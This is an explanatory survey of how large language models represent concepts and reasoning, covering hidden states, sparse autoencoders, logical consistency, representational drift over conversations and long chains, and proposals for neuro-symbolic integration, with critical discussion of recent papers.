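# Logical structure for stable concepts and reliable reasoning in large language models

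## Concepts, rules and chains of inference in a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it to predict the next token across enormous quantities of text, and the resulting model can answer questions, write programs and work through problems in several steps. Developers don't write concepts or rules of inference into the model by hand. Whatever in the model corresponds to "bird", or to the fact that birds are animals, forms during training as patterns of numbers, which can shift with wording and context. Models also make more mistakes as a chain of inferences grows longer. Logic uses explicit statements and rules with fixed meanings, and some researchers have proposed combining it with language models in the hope of keeping the models' concepts stable and making their reasoning more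 accurate and easier to inspect.

Suppose a language model is told that an albatross is a bird, that birds are animals, and that animals are mortal, and is then asked whether an albatross is mortal. Even this simple question takes two inferences, from bird to animal and from animal to mortal. A model that answers "yes" may have made both, or it may have learned the answer from a sentence in its training data and skipped the reasoning. The answer alone does not show which happened, so we need to know how the network represents "bird" and what exactly a rule is.

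### Hidden states and features

A model that receives the question first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in a large model. The vector then passes through dozens of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so information from early layers stays available to late ones (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*). The vector at a given token and layer is called the hidden state. Attention heads, which are parts of a layer, carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. By the middle of the network, the hidden state at "albatross" contains information from the words before it, so the word has a different hidden state in a field guide than in a poem about a cursed ship.

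The usual hypothesis is that a hidden state represents a concept such as "bird" as a direction in the space of all possible hidden states. The further a hidden state extends in the "bird" direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers can measure this by taking the dot product of the hidden state and a vector pointing in that direction (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). They can also add the "bird" vector to the hidden state to push the model's output towards birds, which is called steering.

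A model needs far more concepts than it has dimensions. If every concept's direction had to be perpendicular to every other, a space of 4,000 dimensions would have room for only 4,000 concepts. But high-dimensional spaces have room for vastly more directions that are *nearly* perpendicular, and the superposition hypothesis is that models use this to represent many concepts in shared dimensions. This causes a little interference. Suppose the "bird" and "ship" directions have a cosine of 0.05, where 0 would mean perpendicular. A strength of 10 on "ship" then adds 0.5 to any reading of "bird". The interference is tolerable while only a few concepts are active at a time. Superposition also explains why single neurons are often hard to interpret: each contributes to many directions, so one neuron may respond to unrelated things. Sawant and Krejčí add that neurons with a single clear meaning appear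 in the same layers, perhaps because the network reserves them for its most frequent features.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the packing. Researchers run a model over a large body of text, save the hidden states at one layer, and train a second, shallow network to rewrite them. For a hidden state x with n entries, this network computes

z = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Dz + d

In the encoding step, the matrix E and the vector e turn x into a much longer list z, for example 32 times as long. The standard version of the function σ sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The decoding step rebuilds the hidden state as x̂, a weighted sum of the columns of D plus a constant d. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The SAE is trained to keep x̂ close to x with very few entries of z above zero. As an example with invented numbers, an SAE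 with 100,000 features might rewrite the hidden state at "albatross" as 6 times a "seabird" direction plus 3 times a "bird" direction plus 1 times a "sailing" direction, with the other 99,997 features at zero.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have known defects. They usually enforce sparsity by penalizing the sum of the activations, which also shrinks activations that should be large, so the SAE systematically underestimates how strongly features are present. A variant called TopK replaces this penalty by keeping only the k largest activations. Some features in very wide SAEs never activate on any text. Scale is also a problem. Sawant and Krejčí suggest that fully disentangling the largest models may take tens to hundreds of millions of features.

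It matters more for logic that features are named only after training, when people (or, more often now, another language model) look at the texts on which a feature is most active and write a description. Neither the two equations nor the training pressure requires that the "bird" feature be active whenever the "albatross" feature is, or even that there be exactly one "bird" feature.

### Propositions, rules and forward chaining

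A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "an albatross is a bird". A rule, or implication, has the form "if A then B", where A and B are propositions. Its truth depends only on the truth of its two parts:

| A: an albatross is a bird | B: an albatross is an animal | If A then B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | **false** |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

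Only the row with a bird that is not an animal breaks the rule. The last two rows look odd to most people at first, because a rule with a false "if" part counts as true whatever follows. For example, "if a computer is a bird, then a computer is an animal" is true. This convention makes sense because the rule applies only to birds.

The table also explains modus ponens, the familiar step of concluding B from A and "if A then B". Knowing A rules out the bottom two rows, and knowing "if A then B" rules out the second. B is true in the only row left.

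Forward chaining is modus ponens on repeat. Start with the known propositions, apply every rule whose "if" part is among them, add the conclusions, and go round again until nothing new appears. "Birds are animals" is really a rule about everything that is a bird, so the subject has to go in first, which gives "if an albatross is a bird, then an albatross is an animal". Then the procedure runs like this:

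1. Known at the start: an albatross is a bird. The rule from bird to animal applies and adds "an albatross is an animal". The rule from animal to mortal cannot apply yet.
2. Now the rule from animal to mortal applies and adds "an albatross is mortal".
3. No rule adds anything further, so the procedure stops.

Each application of a rule is a hop, and the albatross example needed two. Test questions for language models usually have the same structure, with some irrelevant statements added. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which nails are made of iron, iron things are metal, metals conduct electricity and insulators do not. The model has to judge the statement "Nails cannot conduct electricity". The first three statements together show that it is false, and the one about insulators is not needed. A forward-chaining program never applies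 the insulator rule, because no known fact matches its "if" part. A language model is not guaranteed to ignore it, because the word "insulators" feeds into the model's hidden states like every other word in the context.

### Consistency and truth

To check a model's answers against rules, one must first extract propositions from it. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) ask the model questions such as "Is an albatross a bird?" and take the probability that the next token is "yes", "true" or similar as the model's probability for the proposition. If the most likely next token is neither a yes nor a no, they record the proposition as undetermined. They use several prompt formats because the answers depend heavily on the format.

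Logical consistency is the absence of contradiction among answers obtained in this way. Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, failed the most basic kind of consistency when it answered "true" to both "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?". Cheng and colleagues repeat a case that involves a chain of inference, in which Macaw, an older question-answering model, answered that a magpie is a bird and that a bird has wings, but that a magpie does not have wings. These models are several generations old, so their examples illustrate the kinds of contradiction better than they indicate how often current models contradict themselves.

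Calanzone and colleagues report that Llama 2 rejected "an albatross is not a living thing" but accepted "an albatross is not an organism", and they count this as a violation of the rule "if not a living thing, then not an organism". As printed, the example doesn't violate the rule, because the model rejected the "if" part, and a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. The model did contradict itself, however, by accepting both that an albatross is an organism and that it is not.

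A model can be consistent and still give false answers. If it denies that an albatross is a bird, an animal or mortal, all three answers are wrong, but it breaks neither rule because it rejects the "if" part of each. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024) reports a similar result for Macaw. After further training on plain statements, roughly 90% of them false, the model drifted towards labelling everything false. Its score for recognising true statements (F1, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.81 to 0.03, while its consistency score fell only from 0.83 to 0.72. The consistency score counts a rule only when the model accepts the "if" part, so a model that accepts almost nothing can break few rules.

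Calanzone and colleagues point out that training a model on rules alone can make it less factually accurate, because rewarding consistency doesn't ensure that the model has its facts right. A model can satisfy the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, then it is mortal" whether or not it treats daffodils as flowers. They therefore add the known fact to the rule. Once "a daffodil is a flower" is fixed as true, only one row of the rule's truth table remains, the one in which the daffodil is also mortal, as in modus ponens.

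Answers that are all true cannot contradict one another or break a true rule, so a contradiction reveals an error. Macaw's three answers about the magpie cannot all be true, and a reader can see this without knowing anything about birds. Logic alone cannot identify which answer is wrong.

### Three senses of stability

Concept stability is a property of a model's internal processing, unlike consistency, which is a property of its answers. The term covers three separate things.

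Invariance means that a concept keeps the same representation across wordings. "Is an albatross a bird?" and "Do albatrosses count as birds?" should activate the same "bird" feature, or move the hidden state along the same direction. Invariance is hard to test, even by comparing only answers. Calanzone and colleagues chose not to measure whether their models answered equivalent questions the same way, because the result depends heavily on how the wordings are sampled.

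Persistence means that the representation lasts through a long text or a long chain of inference. A story might introduce Gustav as an albatross on page one and then use only his name for thirty pages. If the concept persists, the hidden state at "Gustav" on page thirty still carries "albatross", and the model can use that to answer a question about whether Gustav will die. Experiments have found that representations shift during a text, which is a large part of why people want to stabilize them.

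Coherence means that the relations between concepts should hold. Wherever "albatross" is active, "bird" and "animal" should be active too, and "flower" should not. Coherence is the sense of stability closest to logic, since "every albatross is a bird" is itself a rule.

A model can have any of these without the others. It could represent "albatross" by the same vector in every sentence and still have nothing that connects the vector to "animal". Improving one does not necessarily improve the others, although papers that promise "stable concepts" seldom separate the three. A model may also not use a concept that is stable in all three senses. Sawant and Krejčí note that finding information in a representation with a probe (a simple classifier that detects information in hidden states) does not explain how the model uses that information to produce its output.

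### Why long chains fail

Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, describe reasoning as a sequence in which each step is a function of the problem, the background knowledge and all the steps before it. In deduction, the function applies a rule. A language model only approximates the function, and a small inaccuracy at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

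If each step in a chain of inference is right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that five steps are all right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It falls to 60% after ten steps and 36% after twenty. To have a 95% chance of getting all twenty steps right, a model would need to be right about 99.7% of the time at each step.

Independence is a strong and fairly pessimistic assumption. If the model's errors cluster, so that it gets every step right on most problems and fails repeatedly on a few hard ones, a five-step chain could succeed up to 95% of the time with the same average accuracy per step. If the errors are spread as evenly as possible, with never more than one in a chain, the figure drops to 75%, so the estimate under independence is near the bottom of the range. A model may also notice a mistake and go back, or reach the right answer by a wrong route. The calculation is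 best read as showing how quickly reliability can fall, and why a small gain per step matters a lot in a long chain.

A forward-chaining program applies rules without error, however long the chain is, so its answer is right if its propositions and rules are right. Errors can still arise at the start, when an ordinary sentence has to be turned into a proposition such as "an albatross is a bird".

### Where logic can enter, and whether it needs to

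Neuro-symbolic integration combines a neural network with explicit symbols and rules in one system. Logic can enter such a system at several points. The training loss, the number that training reduces, can include a penalty for answers that break a rule. Researchers can build category relations into the features they read from a model, so that "albatross" falls under "bird" by construction. While the model runs, a program can check which concepts are active, apply rules to them and change the activations to match the conclusions. The network itself can use vector operations that behave like operations on symbols, binding a subject to a property and retrieving that property later. The model can also write its reasoning in logical notation, and either carry out the inferences itself or pass them to a symbolic solver, a program that derives conclusions by exact rules.

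Researchers and AI developers disagree about whether any of this is necessary. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue against the view that "scaling is all you need", meaning that larger models with more data and computation will learn to reason reliably by themselves. Their central argument is that a system that reasons logically should reach the same conclusion whether the argument concerns albatrosses or magpies, and even if someone has renamed the symbols, while language models may excel at problems they have met in training and stumble on slight variants. They conclude that a logical solver separate from the LLM is unavoidable, though they call the neuro-symbolic approach likely necessary, but not sufficient, for progress. Others expect scale to be enough. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he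 still held the hypothesis he had written up in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which holds that computation, data and a training objective that scales matter far more than clever design.

Later events have not settled the matter, partly because both camps can cite them as support. The studies that Belle and Marcus cite tested models from 2025 or earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. In September 2026 the ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved them by building compact symbolic models of how each one worked. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily" vindicating and said the key unknown was how robust the ability is. A believer in scale could reply that a large trained model produced the symbols. A month later OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results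 from an unreleased model. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system might be a real step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, in a field where answers can be verified. The dispute depends largely on what counts as symbolic. In a footnote, Belle and Marcus leave open whether a language model with a Python interpreter is neuro-symbolic in the same way as one with a logic solver. If it is, most leading systems are already neuro-symbolic, and the claim that scale alone will not suffice becomes very hard to test.

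## How concept representations change with context and during reasoning

The potential for logic to stabilize a language model's concepts depends on how unstable they are without it. Researchers have measured this instability mostly in open models of up to 72 billion parameters, because doing so requires access to hidden states. Their experiments consistently find that representations change, though some of the changes are useful.

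### The same concept in different formats

To test invariance, an experimenter keeps the concept fixed and varies how the prompt presents it. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) did this in *Causality ≠ Invariance* with seven relations between words, such as antonym (hot and cold), category (apple and fruit) and cause (rain and wet). Each prompt gave a few examples of one relation, then a new word for the model to pair in the same way. The examples were English word pairs, word pairs in another language, or English multiple-choice questions. The researchers ran 1,050 such prompts through two sizes each of the open models Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

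The researchers built two vectors from each prompt. The *function vector* is the sum of the outputs of the few attention heads that most affect the answer. To find these heads, the researchers scrambled the examples (house and cold, eagle and small) so that the relation disappeared, then inserted one head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The *concept vector* is the same kind of sum, but over heads chosen by comparing each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. The researchers favoured heads whose outputs were similar when two prompts shared a relation, whatever the prompts' format.

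Function vectors depended heavily on format. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, almost regardless of the relation. Vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions. Concept vectors instead grouped by relation, though format still had some effect. The top 20 attention heads found by each method did not overlap in Llama 3.1 70B, and at most four overlapped in the other models.

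The researchers then steered the model with each vector. They mixed examples of antonyms with examples of English-to-French translation and asked for a completion of "salty". Left alone, Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% to the start of the French "salé" and 2% to "sweet". Adding an antonym vector changed the probabilities by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
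|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (beginnings of French words) | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

These models contain a fairly steady representation of "antonym", but a different representation mainly produces the answer. When Opiełka and colleagues transplanted activations between formats, they again found the function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads. Concept vectors also had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation to amplify. The evidence is thinner for multiple choice, where transplanting from the other formats raised the probability of the right answer by at most 0.02. The researchers suggest that the concept-vector heads may detect the relation while others carry it out, or may be a backup. Either way, reading a steady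 feature may reveal which concept is present without giving much control over what the model does with it.

### Truth over the course of a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested persistence. They looked for a direction that separates true answers from false ones in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", completed each with both "Yes" and "No", and recorded the hidden state at the answer. A logistic regression then learned to tell the true answers from the false ones. Its performance on a set of questions is the margin

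margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the regression's score, a⁺ the true answer to question q and a⁻ the false one. A negative margin means that false answers look more factual than true ones.

A short prompt turned the margin negative. In it, the user said it was "opposite day", and the context showed two questions with reversed answers. This might only mean that the direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore refitted the direction on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to follow the truth in both cases.

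The refitted direction still flipped in longer conversations, but mainly on the topic under discussion. In one conversation, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers replayed both as though it had. Accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% with no conversation to 95% after either one. Accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, and on questions about consciousness from 86.4% to 36.4%. The margins on both topics became negative. The chakras result is clearer because the "true" answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute.

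At the same point in the conversation, one direction still separated true from false statements about general science but had them reversed for chakras. The direction still tracked truth on general science, but the statements about chakras had moved along it. Lampinen and colleagues think this reflects the role the model is playing more than a change in what it has learned. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model, the representations flipped back and forth with each speaker. A science-fiction story in the context had much less effect than a conversation. The flip was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so it may get worse with scale.

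This complicates any method that reads propositions from hidden states, because a probe that is accurate at the start of a conversation can be wrong by the end. It also complicates steering. A vector that pushed Gemma towards "yes" in an empty context pushed it towards "no" after the chakras conversation, though the same kind of vector worked as expected after the consciousness conversation.

Behaviour can also persist when it shouldn't. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) models a conversation as a two-state Markov chain, in which a behaviour is either present or absent at each turn and its probability at the next turn depends on its current state. The paper measures carry-over by the trace of the transition matrix, which is the probability that a present behaviour stays present plus the probability that an absent one stays absent. This sum would be 1 if the previous turn made no difference, so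 a higher value means that the behaviour tends to carry over. The paper reports such carry-over and a corresponding pattern in the hidden states, with a weaker correlation in conversations that jump between unrelated topics.

### How sparse autoencoders lose a category

SAEs systematically tend to break coherence, the requirement that "bird" be active whenever "albatross" is. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) distinguish two effects. In feature splitting, a concept with one feature in a small SAE has several in a larger one, as when "math" becomes "algebra" and "geometry". This does little harm because a reader can find the narrower features and group them.

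Feature absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for the model Gemma 2 2B, one feature looked like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small "starts with S" component. That component was about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much. Switching off the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but it had little effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component.

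The pressure for sparsity produces absorption whenever one concept implies another. Suppose the hidden state at "albatross" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "bird" and one for "albatross". An SAE with one feature along each direction must activate both at strength 1, so a penalty on the sum of activations equals 2. If the "albatross" feature instead points diagonally between the two directions, it can reconstruct the hidden state exactly on its own at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. The "bird" feature is then active for every bird except the albatross, so the rule "if albatross, then bird" does not hold for the features.

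Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by training a small SAE on synthetic data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, it absorbed the general feature into the specific one. They then found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested, including TopK SAEs. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, since it ignores cases where absorption is spread across several features or the main feature is only weakly active. They tested only first-letter features in fairly small models.

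A linear probe on the same hidden states correctly classified "short" as a word starting with S, so the error came from the SAE. The model's own representation may have been coherent. SAE features can also miss a concept that a text describes only by simile, which matters for methods such as *ActivationReasoning* (2025) that apply rules to those features.

### Change that helps

To solve a puzzle that gives familiar words new meanings, a model must stop relying on the old ones. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied this with BlocksWorld, a planning test in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. A disguised version keeps the rules but replaces the words with unrelated ones, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". QwQ-32B, an open model that writes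 long chains of reasoning, solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 33% of the disguised ones (35% in the paper's main table). Its reasoning averaged about 3,600 tokens on the ordinary puzzles and 16,000 on the disguised ones. GPT-4.1, which wasn't trained to reason at such length, fell from 92% to 18%.

Accuracy depended heavily on the words used to disguise the puzzle. Across 14 sets of replacement words, it ranged from 5% for gardening terms (plant, harvest, nurture, prune) to 48% for an assortment of dark mystical verbs. The model seems to have more trouble abandoning the usual meanings of words that already belong together. Accuracy was 65% with a further set of random letter strings, but the researchers left that set out of their analysis because the model recognised the puzzle as BlocksWorld.

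Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged the hidden states at each action's words at regular points in the reasoning, then subtracted the average over all four actions. The resulting vectors for the same action under different disguises grew more similar until about 7,000 tokens in, when their similarity levelled off. Vectors for different actions moved apart. The model gained invariance across disguises because its representation of "attack" didn't persist. A method that kept "attack" fixed to its dictionary meaning would have prevented this.

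The researchers then tested whether the refined vectors affect performance. They took vectors from late in successful runs and mixed them into early reasoning on 100 new puzzles per disguise. Between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they replaced each hidden state at an action word with a mix of two thirds the original state and one third the refined vector, rescaled to the original length. Performance rose by a statistically significant average of 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points at layers 20 and 40. Gains at layers 30 and 50 were small enough to be due to chance. The largest gain for any single disguise, at its best layer, was 11 points. Mixing in random vectors at layer 20 slightly lowered performance. In the reverse test, subtracting refined vectors lowered performance by 2.9 points more than subtracting shuffled ones.

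These effects are in the expected direction but weak. Across eight combinations of layer and vector, the significant results have one-sided p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would survive a standard correction for that many tests. Shuffled vectors, which pair each action with the wrong meaning, also helped in late layers. QwQ kept reasonable accuracy even when the researchers replaced all the actions with the same vector, so much of the relevant information must be elsewhere. QwQ's base model adapted its representations almost as quickly when it read QwQ's reasoning. Adaptation therefore can't be what distinguishes reasoning models, although the long texts they write give it time to happen.

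### Steering against reasoning drift

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models*, use "reasoning drift" to mean a model getting locked into a flawed pattern of reasoning. Their remedy is a form of steering that uses no rules of logic. The details here come from Paper Notes' summary of the same title, which appears to be machine-written and deserves some caution.

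One study used mathematical solutions with 100 alternative continuations at each step, and labeled every step with one of eight roles, such as setting up the problem, planning, computing or checking. Replacing an early step switched the outcome between right and wrong more than 47% of the time, much more often than replacing a later step. Failed solutions tended to go straight from the question to a plan and to leave out steps that deal with uncertainty.

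For each move from role i to role j, the method stores a steering vector, which is the average activation of good steps minus the average activation of bad ones. It also stores typical activations for healthy and failing moves. As the model writes, the method compares each token's activation with both. If the failing pattern is closer, it adds the steering vector in proportion to the similarity. Otherwise it leaves the activation unchanged.

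Paper Notes reports gains on every benchmark listed. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went from 35.0% to 55.6% on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, and from 82.5% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the first gain is about six problems. Vectors for the wrong source or target role helped only slightly, and fully random ones badly damaged the reasoning, so the match between vector and situation seems to matter. However, the drift in this work is in the kind of step the model takes next. The method tracks no concept such as "bird", so the gains don't show that steadier concepts improve reasoning.

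*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) measures more directly how steadily activations change from layer to layer. Its method, AdaRAS, shifts the activations of selected neurons, mostly in late layers. On AIME problems, this steering reduced fluctuation between layers but hardly changed a second measure, which the paper uses as an indicator of meaning. Because the steering alters many things at once, this result can't separate the benefit of smoother paths from the steering's other effects.

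### Building new concepts during a run

Chaudhry (2026), in *Recursive Concept Evolution for Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, starts from the opposite complaint, that representations change too little. If training never gave a model a direction for some abstraction, Chaudhry argues, writing more text won't create one. The proposed system leaves the model's weights fixed and adds a library of "concepts". Each concept is a 16-dimensional subspace of the hidden states, given by a matrix B with 16 perpendicular columns of length 1. At one layer the system changes the hidden state h to

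h′ = h + Σ gᵢ Bᵢ Bᵢᵀ h

A small network selects two concepts for each input and sets their strengths gᵢ, which sum to 1. When the model's uncertainty about the next token is high, a second network proposes new subspaces based on the current hidden state. The system adds a proposed subspace to the library if it captures enough of the hidden state to outweigh a penalty for complexity. It later merges concepts that work well together.

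The formula doesn't fully support the argument. BBᵀh is the part of the hidden state h that already lies in the subspace. The update amplifies that part, at most doubling it, and adds nothing if h has no component there. Strengthening existing directions may well be useful, but it doesn't create a missing one.

The reported gains look large. With Mistral-7B, the system scored 28.0% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, compared with 12.4% for the plain model and 19.7% for DisCO, a fine-tuning method and the strongest of five baselines. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the system scored 47.4%, the plain model 28.6% and DisCO 41.3%.

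The plain model's 12.4% is hard to believe. When the ARC Prize launched that benchmark in 2025, it reported that language models without extended reasoning scored 0%, and Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023. The paper also lists scores for Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B that are labeled "projected" in the caption, yet the paper discusses the Qwen scores as results. None of the baselines is an ordinary low-rank adapter (a small set of extra trainable weights) of similar size trained on the same data, so the gain could come from the added training alone. The system built its 47 concepts during 10,000 steps of training before the tests, so the scores don't show that creating concepts during a run helps. Several references, including the one for DisCO, have what look like placeholder identifiers. The results are weak evidence until someone reproduces them.

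### Whether instability causes errors

Showing that an unstable representation causes an error requires changing only the representation and checking whether the error goes away. Predicting errors is easier. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) tracks the path of a model's hidden states over the turns of a task, measuring how sharply the path bends and how its spread changes. Across four tasks and three models, these signals separated failed attempts from successful ones before the attempts ended. Failing paths reversed direction and settled too early. Using the signals to trigger extra reasoning at critical turns raised success on τ-Bench, a test of agents that handle customer requests, from 24.1% to 39.6% and cut token use by 11.2%. Because this intervention added reasoning instead of changing only the representation, the unstable path may have been a symptom rather than a cause.

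Syllogisms, short arguments whose validity depends only on their form, provide the closest thing to a direct test of invariance. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models towards representations that ignore the content. Steering beat written step-by-step reasoning in every scenario. On Qwen and Gemma models it performed within about 7% of fine-tuning, sometimes better and sometimes worse, and on Mistral-7B it outperformed fine-tuning. This is decent evidence that dependence on content causes some errors in syllogisms, though these take only an inference or two.

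| Work | Sense of stability | Link to reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|
| Opiełka and colleagues | Invariance across formats | The invariant representation hardly drives the answer |
| *Abstract Activation Spaces* | Invariance across content | Steering towards it helps with syllogisms |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Persistence over a conversation | Flips accompany wrong answers; cause untested |
| *Old Habits Die Hard* | Persistence of behaviour | Accompanies carried-over behaviour |
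| Chanin and colleagues | Coherence of SAE features | The defect is in the tool |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | Invariance, gained through change | Small causal effect, in favour of change |
| Zhang and colleagues | None of the three | Steering the type of step raises accuracy |

None of these experiments follows a single concept through a chain of inferences, finds the step where its representation went wrong, and repairs it there. Long chains would fail more often than short ones even if concepts were perfectly stable. Checking for contradictions wouldn't necessarily reveal the cause either, because the most common failure on DRIFT-Bench, a set of constraint problems, left the model's state logically consistent, according to AI Accelerator Institute's *is multi turn reasoning broken*.

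## Logical structure that models learn on their own

Ordinary training may already build some logical structure into a model's hidden states. A method for better reasoning only has to find and use that structure where it exists, but must add it where it is missing. Researchers have looked for such structure in whole deductions, single propositions, the relation between a category and its members, and single steps of multi-hop reasoning.

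### The path of a deduction

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, asked whether two arguments with the same logical form but different subjects move a model's hidden states in the same way. They had GPT-5 write 30 abstract patterns of deduction with 8 to 16 steps each, then rewrite every pattern as sentences on 20 topics in four languages (English, Chinese, German and Japanese). One nine-step pattern includes the rules "if A then B" and "if B then C", the premise A, and the conclusions B and C. In the weather version, moisture converges over a city, so thunderclouds develop, so heavy rain falls. In the finance version, a firm earns over three times what it owes in interest, so it counts as able to pay, so the bank approves a loan.

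The researchers gave a model each text one step at a time, keeping the earlier steps in its context. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of the newest step, which produced one vector yₜ for step t. A nine-step argument thus becomes nine points, and from these they computed:

- **Position**, the vector yₜ itself.
- **Velocity**, the change from one step to the next, yₜ − yₜ₋₁.
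- **Menger curvature**, 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three successive points.

If θ is the angle between two successive velocities, the curvature is

κ = 2 sin θ / ‖yₜ₊₁ − yₜ₋₁‖

where the double bars stand for length. A path that goes one unit east and then one unit north turns by 90° and ends √2 units from its start, so its curvature is 2/√2, or about 1.41. The same turn with steps twice as long has half the curvature, and a straight path has none.

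To compare two texts, the researchers took the average cosine similarity of their positions and of their velocities, and the correlation between their curvatures. These are the results for Qwen3 0.6B, a small open model:

| What the texts share | Position | Velocity | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical pattern | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
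| Logical pattern, with steps shuffled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Position mostly reflects the language of the text. The logical pattern matters most for velocity and curvature, and shuffling the steps destroys this effect. Five other models with up to 8 billion parameters gave similar figures. Zhou and colleagues conclude that logic controls the velocity of a model's reasoning. They take this as evidence against the "stochastic parrot" view that language models recombine word patterns without understanding them.

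That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. A velocity similarity of 0.17 is small. At that cosine, one vector accounts for only about 3% of the other's squared length, so most of the movement at each step comes from something other than the logical pattern. The curvature result is more impressive, but the texts share more than logic. GPT-5 was told to keep the same number of steps in the same order in each rewrite. The weather text and the finance text both open with two "if … then" sentences and a "for any" sentence, continue with two short facts, and end with conclusions that cite earlier steps, as in "from [1] and [5]". The same citations appear across topics and languages. A model that represented only sentence types and step numbers would follow similar paths through both texts.

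Shuffling doesn't rule out the possibility that similarity depends only on sentence type. If each text was shuffled separately, as the near-zero scores suggest, the comparison matched a conditional in one text with a conclusion in another, so similarity would collapse either way. The experiments vary only topic, language and order. A stricter control would keep the sentence types and citations but make one of the inferences invalid.

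GPT-5 had written every step, so the models also drew no conclusions of their own. Zhou and colleagues state that they therefore cannot relate their measures to the accuracy of a model's output. A model could follow the "right" path while reading a deduction and still fail to produce one itself.

*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) calls the analysis largely theoretical and centred on idealized logical structures, and *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) points out that it uses only the last layer and needs a text already divided into steps. Both papers use the paths of hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones on ordinary benchmarks. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) finds that a reasoning model's hidden states changed more during correct solutions than during incorrect ones, most clearly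 in subjects that demand reasoning more than knowledge. The link was much weaker in a model without reasoning training. These results connect the amount and shape of hidden-state movement to correctness, which is a different claim from the one about logical form.

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) comes closest to a replication. It applied the curvature measure to problems that take 6 to 11 reasoning steps. Curvature stayed stable in BERT, an older model that processes text in both directions at once, but drifted markedly in a Qwen model, which processes text from left to right, as nearly all current LLMs do. If curvature does reflect logical structure, that structure is less stable in the kind of model people use for long chains of reasoning.

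*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) offers more direct evidence that some logical structure has to be added. It trains a separate network, a logic encoder, to turn texts into vectors that reflect their logical structure, and then tests whether the vector for a chain follows a simple pattern:

chain up to step n ≈ chain up to step n − 1 + step n alone + a fixed shift

The shift was shared across examples in the encoder's vectors. The paper ran the same test on the LLM's own last-layer hidden states, averaged over the text, a representation close to the one Zhou and colleagues used. The comparison suggests that the encoder learned the shared shift and the LLM did not already have it. The two papers test different properties, so both could be right, but the newer result makes it harder to assume that every model learns a logical geometry on its own.

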